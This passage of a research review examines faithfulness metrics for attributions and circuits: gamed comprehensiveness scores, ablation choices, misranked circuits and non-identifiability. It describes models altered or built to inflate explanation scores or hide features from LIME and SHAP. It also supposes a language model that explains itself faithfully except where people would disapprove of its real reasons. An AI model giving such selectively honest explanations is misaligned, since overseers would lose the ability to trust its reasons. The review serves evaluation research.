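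In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo found a weakness that ROAD shares with ROAR. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, because the blur uses none. Yet blurring maps before testing them improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78.

This is probably because deleting pixels according to a blurred map removes solid blocks instead of scattered pixels. When Song and colleagues deleted a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, a retrained network still classified 71% correctly, because the surviving pixels showed most of what was missing. When they deleted a random rectangle of the same total area, accuracy fell to 28%. Neither deletion used any knowledge of the model. An attribution may therefore score better than randomly scattered pixels just because it is blockier,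 and a random rectangle would be a more demanding comparison.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD as a check against leakage on three ImageNet classifiers, alongside ordinary deletion tests and measures of whether the attribution falls on the labelled object. The object-based measures avoid deletion but, like agreement with human rationales, are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

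## Can a faithfulness score rise while the explanation stays the same?

A faithfulness score depends on both the explanation and how the model reacts to altered inputs, so changing that reaction can raise the score while the explanation stays the same. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved scores this way in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) left the model unchanged and searched for the explanation that scored best on the same kind of measure. They found little wrong with the result.

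### Searching for the best score

Researchers usually invent a method such as LIME and then check its comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts those criteria wouldn't just search for the explanation with the best score. For some criteria, an existing method already produces that explanation. Occlusion, for example, always gets a rank correlation of 1 on a criterion that compares attributions with the drops in the model's score from deleting each word alone.

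Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to optimise because they involve deleting several words together. Zhou and Shah average each one over every cut-off, from no words to all of them, and maximise

Δ = comprehensiveness − sufficiency

Δ depends only on the order of the words, but a sentence of 19 words, the average length in their data, has about 10¹⁷ possible orders. They therefore use beam search, which tries each word as the most important one and keeps up to 100 of the best choices. It then tries every remaining word in second place after each of those, keeps the 100 best pairs, and continues until it has ranked the whole sentence. The search can score a partial ranking because Δ is a sum with one term per cut-off, and each term depends only on which words rank above that cut-off. It may still miss the best ranking if it discards the start of that ranking for scoring poorly.

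They tested the search on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, using a language model that classifies each sentence as positive or negative.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Δ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
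| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one partial ranking at each step cut this to 0.38 seconds and still gave a Δ of 0.697.

### Checks for overfitting

The search might have exploited the formula for Δ without finding the words that matter, so Zhou and Shah scored its rankings on four other criteria. It did best on one, where 25.2% of the words had to be deleted to change the predicted class, compared with 28.1% for LIME. On two others it was competitive but not first. Random rankings scored highest on the fourth, which rewards a score that rises steadily as words are added back from least to most important. Zhou and Shah argue that this criterion is faulty, because under a correct ranking the words that count against the prediction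 are added back first and lower the score.

Zhou and Shah also tested whether the search had found words that have a huge effect in one odd sentence fragment and almost none elsewhere. If it had, slightly shuffling its rankings should ruin their scores. When they added random noise to every method's rankings, the search's scores fell a little faster than the others on two criteria, but its rankings remained competitive even under heavy noise.

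For their last check, they created a known ground truth by giving each review a random label and then altering its text to match. In one version, they planted a sentence such as "A total waste of time." in negative reviews and "I like this movie." in positive ones. A model trained on these reviews can only be accurate by using the planted text, so a good explanation should rank the planted words highest. The table gives the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top.

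| Method | One word added | Sentence added to both classes | Sentence added to positive reviews only | Common words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random order | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The search did best when only positive reviews had an added sentence. Deleting that sentence turns a positive review into one the model was trained to classify as negative, so the score falls sharply. When both classes have added sentences, deleting one leaves a kind of review that was absent from the training data. In that case, the plain gradient found slightly more of the planted words than the search did, although its Δ on the ordinary film-review model was less than a third of the search's.

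Zhou and Shah conclude that their checks largely dispel the worries about overfitting. The results on the other criteria and the noise test seem to support this, but the planted sentences show that the ranking with the best Δ doesn't always best identify what the model uses.

### A criterion and a method as one definition

Zhou and Shah draw a more general conclusion, that a criterion and an explanation method are two forms of one definition. Any criterion defines a method (picking the explanation with the best score), and any method defines a criterion (closeness to the explanation that method would give). LIME would get the best possible score for closeness to LIME, but nobody would take that as evidence for LIME. A win on comprehensiveness is better evidence only if there is an independent reason to care how removing words changes the model's output.

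Planted ground truth is different because the explanation method has no record of which words the tester planted, so it can't search directly for the best score. Zhou and Shah also recommend testing whether explanations measurably help people with a practical task, such as finding an accidental pattern that a model relies on.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, treat the best-scoring attribution as a substitute for the missing ground truth. They train a network to produce attributions that score well on faithfulness criteria. On 12 tasks, the network had the best or joint-best average rank across ten criteria, but they had used the same ten to filter its training examples.

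They also prove that a single attribution can be optimal on all ten criteria, assuming that some attribution has the highest possible correlation with the drops in score for every collection of deletions. The four-feature model from Shanklin and colleagues has no such attribution. Removing feature 1 lowers the score more than removing feature 3, and removing feature 2 lowers it more than removing feature 4, so the attribution would have to give features 1 and 2 a larger total than features 3 and 4. But removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19, and removing features 1 and 2 together lowers it by only 14, so the attribution would also have to give features 3 and 4 the larger total.

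Optimising one criterion can also make another worse. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search for image regions that support a prediction when the rest of the image is hidden. On one classifier, their improved search raised the insertion area (higher is better) from 0.668 to 0.685, but it also raised the deletion area (lower is better) from 0.046 to 0.072.

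### Changing the model

Hsia and colleagues kept the explanations and changed the model. Their altered classifiers classify whole texts as before but respond differently to masked ones, in ways that improve the explanation's faithfulness scores. They tested this on Movies, a set of film reviews, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, using the top 10% of words as the rationale. They define sufficiency with the opposite sign, so the table reverses the sign of their scores so that lower is still better.

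| Dataset and method | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sufficiency before | Sufficiency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Movies, integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Movies, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
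| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

The classifiers' performance on whole texts did not change on either dataset. Comprehensiveness had more room to improve than sufficiency. On Movies, the original model was 85.8% confident in its prediction when it had only the rationale, and 77.7% confident when the rationale was removed. For the altered model, these figures were 100% and 1.6%.

Altering the model can improve the score of even random explanations. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, randomly chosen words had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 with the altered model, while no real method scored above 0.31 with the original. The random words had a worse sufficiency than attention (0.29 against 0.16, where lower is better), but their combined score, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, was 0.47, compared with 0.11 for the best real method.

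These scores are correct in the sense that deleting the rationale makes the altered model's confidence collapse. But users give the model whole reviews, and we can no longer infer how it handles those from its behaviour on masked ones. The same thing can happen by chance, as in Hase and colleagues' example of two models that react differently to a mask token.

The explanations themselves are also open to manipulation, since developers can build models that hide a feature from LIME and SHAP.

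Hsia and colleagues also found that explanations which encode the label can do well on EVAL-X, whose evaluator learns from randomly masked inputs. For each film review, they used nothing about the model except its prediction, and highlighted the ten words in the review most typical of the predicted class in the training data. EVAL-X classified 83.7% of reviews correctly from these words, and 92.4% when 100 words were highlighted, compared with 92.5% for the model on whole reviews. Hsia and colleagues count only a drop of more than 10% as detecting the encoding, so the ten-word and 100-word versions passed. A one-word version scored 61.5% and failed.

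This fits Puli and colleagues' proof that EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one. The highlighted words carry sentiment, so EVAL-X correctly scores them as predictive of the label, but it doesn't test whether the model used them.

### Changing the test

A score can also improve when both the model and the explanation stay the same. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) measured the area under a deletion curve, where lower is better, for three attribution methods on handwritten digits. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score back through the network one layer at a time, came last with 25.19 when they replaced deleted pixels with random noise. It came first with 19.31 when they blurred the pixels instead. Researchers commonly use both replacements. On chest X-rays, each of the three methods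 came first under some choice of ordinary settings.

Choosing the most favourable settings for LRP alone lowered its area from 25.20 to 7.86 on the digits. Part of that drop is probably a change of scale, because one setting is the number of pixels removed at each step, and larger steps leave fewer scores to add up. The reversals in ranking are more worrying. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks, which makes it harder to pick a convenient test but takes much more computing.

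### Scores for an honest, fixed model

Zhou and Shah's results conflict with Hsia and colleagues' less than they seem to. Zhou and Shah study a fixed model and find that explanations with better scores mostly hold up on other tests. Hsia and colleagues show that someone who can change the model can improve the score without improving the explanation, and they conclude that the criteria are unsuitable as benchmarks. Their conclusion is convincing when researchers submit their own models to a public ranking or a company reports scores for a model it has tuned, but less so when an auditor compares several explanations of one model that nobody has adjusted for the test.

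Some developers change the model for good reasons. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes networks that learn to output a small sufficient set of features with each prediction. This training might make a network rely on fewer features or mainly change how it handles missing ones, and either could produce a good sufficiency score. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) raises a similar concern about language models that explain themselves in words. If developers train on both faithfulness scores and human approval, a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons.

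*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for a faithful attribution. The attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. The second condition would exclude many accidental reactions to masked text. But Hsia and colleagues trained part of their altered classifier on masked inputs, so that classifier arguably meets it. A tester would also need to know what the model learned to do with those inputs.

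For a fixed model that nobody has tuned for the test, a higher comprehensiveness score shows that deleting one explanation's top-ranked words lowers the output more than deleting another's, at least with the chosen replacement values. But comprehensiveness, like the insertion and deletion areas, is not a fair way to compare explanations of different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two models that each add up four weighted features, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. If every feature equals 1, the weights are the true attributions. Removing the features from largest to smallest gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 in the first model, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.75. The second model averages 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because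 its model relies on fewer features.

On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. They therefore find each model's lowest and highest possible scores, using exhaustive search for short texts and a beam search inspired by Zhou and Shah's for long ones, and calculate

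normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Normalising the scores often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of the methods within each model. On a dataset of news articles, the rank correlation between the original and normalised comprehensiveness scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods.

Normalising doesn't help with the lending models. Under AND, OR and the average, Δ is 0 for either order of the two features, so even a random ranking gets the best possible Δ.

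## What do faithfulness scores for circuits inside a network measure?

The criteria discussed so far involve changing a model's input. A circuit is a claim about a network's internal components, so researchers test it by changing the signals that pass between them. They leave the circuit intact, replace the signals outside it, and check whether the network still behaves as before.

### A circuit for choosing a name

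*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. The task is called indirect-object identification because Mary is the indirect object.

Each of the model's 12 layers contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP, which processes the information at each word separately. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads. One group detects that "John" has appeared twice. A second group uses this to steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

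They measured performance with logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. In the full model, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, or odds of about 35 to 1. With every head outside the circuit switched off, the difference was 3.10, or odds of about 22 to 1. The circuit therefore kept 87% of the logit difference.

But the 87% score also depended on components outside the circuit, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running during their tests. Removing a single MLP usually did little harm, except in the first layer, but removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. These later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group, but the score doesn't reflect their absence from the circuit because the tests never removed them.

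### Three ways to switch a component off

Ablation replaces a component's signal with a value that someone has to choose. Suppose a component sends 11 for half of all sentences and 9 for the rest, depending on which name is repeated. Zero ablation replaces the signal with 0, which is far from anything the later components normally receive. Mean ablation uses 10, which removes the information about the name and keeps whatever is common to all the sentences. Resampling uses the signal from a different sentence, so the value is a realistic 9 or 11 but may carry false information about the current sentence.

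Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead. They took the averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to detect.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much these decisions matter for the same task. Resampling gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components, not the connections between them. Faithfulness also rose with the number of sentences averaged over. They point out that researchers who had made different choices might have found a different circuit, and so a different algorithm.

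Resampling also helps define the task. If the replacement sentence swaps one name for a random one, a circuit scores well by ranking the right name above a random name. That is easier than identifying which of two names in the sentence is the indirect object, and a different set of heads might be enough to do it.

### One ratio and two goals

Wang and colleagues reported faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's. Gaps are hard to compare across tasks, so many researchers now use a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts inside language models, define it as

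faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a performance measure such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The ratio is 0 if the circuit performs only as well as the fully ablated network and 1 if it performs as well as the full network. If full ablation reduced the logit difference between the names to 0, the indirect-object circuit would score 3.10/3.56 = 0.87.

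The ratio can exceed 1, because some components work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. A circuit that omits them can prefer "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. This is good if the aim is to find the components that help with the task, but bad if the aim is to describe everything the model does. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers used "faithfulness" for both aims, and sometimes searched for circuits with one in mind and scored them by the other. They therefore split it into two scores:

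circuit performance ratio = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

circuit-model distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

In both, f is the faithfulness ratio and Cₖ is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the network's connections. A higher performance ratio is better, and the best distance is 0. They estimate the areas by measuring f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. This avoids picking one circuit size, much as the deletion and insertion curves avoid picking one cut-off for a rationale.

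Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1 over the rest, while another method's always have a faithfulness of 1. The first method gets the better performance ratio (1.1 against 1), but the second gets the better distance (0 against 0.1).

Both scores are computed from average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the full model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two sentences, a circuit that has 5 on one and 1 on the other gets a perfect faithfulness of 1 without matching the model on either.

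Methods also score better on the benchmark when they resemble its test, as Han and colleagues found for attributions. The benchmark evaluates circuits by resampling from a fixed partner for each input. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, had a distance of 0.03 when it used the same partners and 0.29 when it used mean ablation, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because the search then matches the evaluation.

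### A faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism

Wang and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a network that has two identical pathways, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR. Either pathway alone produces the right output, so a circuit with only C₁ is perfectly faithful. Likewise, in the OR lending model, a rationale naming only the applicant's job had perfect sufficiency despite leaving out her repayment record.

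To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues require a circuit to keep behaving like the model when both suffer the same damage. If M is the full model and F is the average logit difference, then for every set K of components in the circuit C,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

In the OR example, if K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still works using C₂, so the gap is large. Here, "circuit completeness" means this special case, in which the tester removes the whole circuit from the model. It resembles comprehensiveness for a rationale. The full criterion is stricter because it also covers every smaller K.

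A set of 26 heads has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets, and more if the same head counts separately at different words, so Wang and colleagues could only test some of them. The gaps were small when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads with the same function. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. A circuit with fewer heads was about as faithful as theirs but had clearly larger gaps on the random subsets and whole groups.

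They also found that the model has backup heads. Removing all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. Some of these heads had behaved quite differently before the removal. A completeness test can therefore activate a pathway that contributes little to the intact model's output. That pathway matters to a developer who wants to disable a behaviour, but someone who only wants to know how the model completed one sentence might reasonably leave it out.

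A third criterion, minimality, guards against padding. Every component v in the circuit should make a difference after the removal of some other set K:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large for some K

The other components have to be removed first because if a circuit contains two redundant parts, C₁ and C₂, removing part of C₁ has no effect until C₂ is removed. All the components in the indirect-object circuit passed the test, although removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

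The circuit also led to a prediction that can be checked without ablation. If the model finds the answer by selecting the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that mentioned the other name instead caused almost no errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but it is still good evidence that the explanation describes something about the intact model.

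### Twenty neurons and a mirror

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured faithfulness and circuit completeness in a small language model trained on children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only eight can be active at once, which makes the neurons easier to interpret and the circuits smaller. For 16 prompts with a predictable next word, they searched for the neurons responsible and calculated

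faithfulness = P(word with only the circuit's neurons) / P(word in the full model)

circuit completeness = P(word with the circuit's neurons set to zero) / P(word in the full model)

Low completeness scores are better, because removing a complete circuit should destroy the prediction. With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the 16 circuits scored at least 0.95 on faithfulness, but only 11 scored 0.2 or less on completeness. Ten met both thresholds, so four of the 14 faithful circuits failed the completeness test. The table shows five of the 16 circuits.

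| Next word | Probability in the full model | Faithfulness | Circuit completeness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| oven | 99.6% | 1.002 | 0.018 |
| chase | 81.5% | 1.112 | 0.338 |
| mirror | 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| paper | 97.7% | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| door | 99.9% | 0.906 | 0.711 |

The prompt for "mirror" was "She brushed her hair and looked in the". Three neurons were enough for a faithfulness of 0.96, but setting those three to zero left 90% of the word's probability intact. With 20 neurons, faithfulness was 1.000, yet the model still gave "mirror" a probability of about 62% without them. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that other pathways support the same word. The faithfulness score alone does not reveal those pathways.

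The gap isn't quite as large as it looks, because near 100% even large changes in the odds barely change the probability. The fall from 99.9% to 62% cut the odds in favour of "mirror" by a factor of at least 400, so the 20 neurons clearly matter. Letting the search use up to 50 neurons also helped. 14 of the 16 circuits then met the completeness threshold at some size, but the circuit for "mirror" never did.

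### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Completeness tests look for missing components, but a faithfulness score can also mislead someone choosing between two circuits of the same size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such pairs on 14 tasks. Four tasks, including the indirect-object task, used ordinary language models with circuits from earlier research. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small models that researchers trained to contain known circuits.

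They scored each circuit on faithfulness and behaviour. For faithfulness, they used 100 prompts to measure the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, which is 0 when the two are identical. For behaviour, they used 100 new prompts and counted how often the circuit's top answer matched the full model's, including the model's mistakes. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse behaviour score.

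They first made circuits by swapping some of a known circuit's components or connections for others, so no search method could have caused the misrankings. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked pairs of these edited circuits in the ordinary language models. The behaviour score stayed the same throughout, and only the ablation used to compute the faithfulness score changed.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
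|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

In Greater-Than, the model has to complete a range of years with a year later than the first, and the behaviour score is how often the circuit does so. Under zero ablation, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had the better behaviour score less than half the time. In the misranked pairs, the more faithful circuit was correct 25.5 percentage points less often than the other, on average. Mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation on the indirect-object task, so zero ablation wasn't always the worst choice.

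Geng and colleagues then compared circuits from four automatic discovery methods. EAP estimates the effect of each connection with a gradient, and EAP-IG does so with a version of integrated gradients. ACDC removes connections whose absence barely changes the output, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The results below combine the four ordinary language-model tasks.

| Method | Misranked under resampling | Average loss in those pairs | Misranked under mean ablation | Misranked under zero ablation |
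|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Even under resampling, the worse circuit received the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Replacing KL divergence with a difference in logits or probabilities gave similar overall rates.

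They attribute this to ablation, which changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. The remaining components still receive signals from outside the circuit, but those signals are now replacements. A circuit may score well because it happens to work well with the replacements, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well on the behaviour test. A similar problem arises when words are deleted from a review, because the model's score then partly reflects how it reacts to strange inputs.

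To test this explanation, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's original signals on some connections outside the circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections and checked on new prompts any that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

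This shows that the replacement signals affect which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence of how often they cause misranking, because the 100 pairs were not a random sample and the search had many chances to succeed on each. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses. Geng and colleagues also warn that the restored signals may contain information the circuit couldn't have computed itself, so they don't propose restoration as a better way to score circuits.

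Their behaviour score has the same weakness as the scores they criticise, because it also comes from running the circuit with resampled signals. The high rates under zero and mean ablation therefore show that these methods disagree with resampling, and treating resampling as correct is an assumption. It has some support, since the known circuits in the ten InterpBench models matched the full models' answers at least 97% of the time under resampling, and circuits generally did worse as more of their original parts were swapped out. But the published circuit for Docstring, a task about completing Python documentation, matched its model only 34% of the time.

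The misranking rates under resampling need a different explanation, because both scores use the same kind of ablation there. One difference between the scores is that KL divergence compares probabilities, while the behaviour score compares only top answers. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 40%. A circuit that gives "Mary" 49% has a divergence of about 0.02 but the wrong top answer. A circuit that gives "Mary" 95% has the right top answer but a divergence of about 0.56. It isn't obvious that the second circuit is the better explanation.

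The losses in these pairs are also small. Each prompt was run with three replacement inputs, so a task with one answer per prompt produces 300 answers, and an average loss of 0.87 to 1.96 points is only about three to six answers. Some of these reversals are probably chance differences between two sets of 100 prompts. The results for zero ablation on Greater-Than are much harder to dismiss, because the two criteria disagree about circuits whose accuracy differs by 25 points. They are reason enough not to choose a circuit by its faithfulness under one type of ablation alone.

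### Is there only one faithful circuit?

A network with two pathways joined by an OR has at least two perfectly faithful circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general result by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who trained small networks on logical functions and checked every candidate explanation. They found that a single network could contain many circuits that made no errors, that the same circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network's internal signals. Researchers call this non-identifiability, because the criteria don't identify a single explanation. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

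Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what this would mean for a company that used a circuit to document its model for regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the system's general logic, so two competent analysts with the same model and software should reach compatible descriptions. Mahale analyzed the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices that included the discovery method, the type of ablation and the faithfulness metric. All the settings came from other researchers' published work. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers it mainly used.

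Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common (28%) described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers they used, the statements a regulator would get about where the behaviour happens still differed 27.1% of the time. Random circuits differed 38.2% of the time by the same measure, so the discovered circuits contain some information.

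Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest, more reassuringly, that different circuits are partial views of the same mechanism. They studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then some other words, then the start of the first sequence again, and has to continue it. They ran the ACDC search three times for each of five conditions in five models, using common words for some circuits and rarer words for others, which produced 75 circuits.

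The circuits contained different sets of connections, and in the largest model only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. But a circuit from one run performed almost exactly as well on another run's test data as on its own. Connections found only for words of one frequency helped nearly as much with words of other frequencies. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

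Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the search is choosing among interchangeable connections. When several connections can do the same job, ACDC can remove any of them as long as the others remain, and small differences in the data decide which ones it keeps. A familiar mechanism survives, in which some heads record which word came before each word, and others use that record to find the earlier sequence and copy the next word. At least 85% of this mechanism's components were in the part that all five conditions shared.

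They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow two rules, one requiring the model to copy from the prompt and the other to recall a memorised answer. In the six models that used different components for the two rules, the tests detected differences in both the structure and function of the circuits.

### Conflict or difference in detail?

Mahale rejects the one-mechanism reading for the indirect-object circuits because two circuits tended to get different examples right. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, hardly more than if their mistakes were unrelated. However, many of these circuits barely did the task. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. Disagreement between circuits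 that perform at chance is weak evidence about whether good explanations conflict.

The corresponding figure from Bayat Makou and colleagues isn't decisive either. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But these circuits were right about 86% to 96% of the time, and at that accuracy, two circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 76% to 92% of examples. The paper's better evidence is that connections help across conditions and that a shared core accounts for nearly all of the circuits' performance. The researchers also replaced each model's internal signals for words of one frequency with its signals for words of another, and in the four larger models the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

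Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. It could easily be true both that one method samples from a set of interchangeable circuits and that methods differ in what they count as part of the circuit. Each main result covers a narrow behaviour in fairly small models, so neither shows what to expect for a large model's answer to an ordinary question.

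Describing circuits in less detail can make them look more alike, but it can also hide real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the part of the circuit shared by all five conditions. In the largest model, it did poorly when they kept only the selected connections, but its accuracy was 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection from the same components. A diagram that names only components may therefore score well because of connections that the search had rejected.

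Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar problem when they compared circuits from two versions of a model trained to predict the next step of a proof. The circuits shared few connections, in some cases hardly more than random circuits would. They seemed to share many attention heads, partly because many heads had tied scores and the software always broke ties in the same way. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

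Whether two faithful circuits conflict depends on what is claimed about them. In the OR network, C₁ and C₂ are each enough to produce the output, but it would be false to say that the output depends on C₁, or that it depends on C₂, because the model still works after losing only one of them. A faithfulness score supports only the claim that a circuit is enough to produce the output, and only for the chosen ablation. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to show that a small part of a network can do a task, but a developer who disables C₁ to stop a harmful behaviour will find that the behaviour continues through C₂.

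## Can a substitute model give the right outputs by the wrong steps?

A circuit made of neurons can be faithful but hard to read, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore train a more readable substitute for parts of the network and trace the circuit through that. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the resulting circuit explains the substitute, and explains the original network only if the substitute is faithful to it.

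### Building a readable substitute

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, traced circuits through transcoders, which stand in for a network's MLPs. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It has many internal units, which researchers call features, but only a few are active at once. Each unit switches on when its weighted sum of the input passes a threshold, and then adds its own fixed vector to the output. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises active units, in the hope that each unit will represent one recognisable thing.

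Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, let each unit write to its own layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is then

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

where a_k is the activity of the units in layer k and W_{k→ℓ} holds the vectors they write to layer ℓ. This design, the cross-layer transcoder, is useful because networks often repeat the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen units in a row. The cross-layer transcoder needed them only in the first layer.

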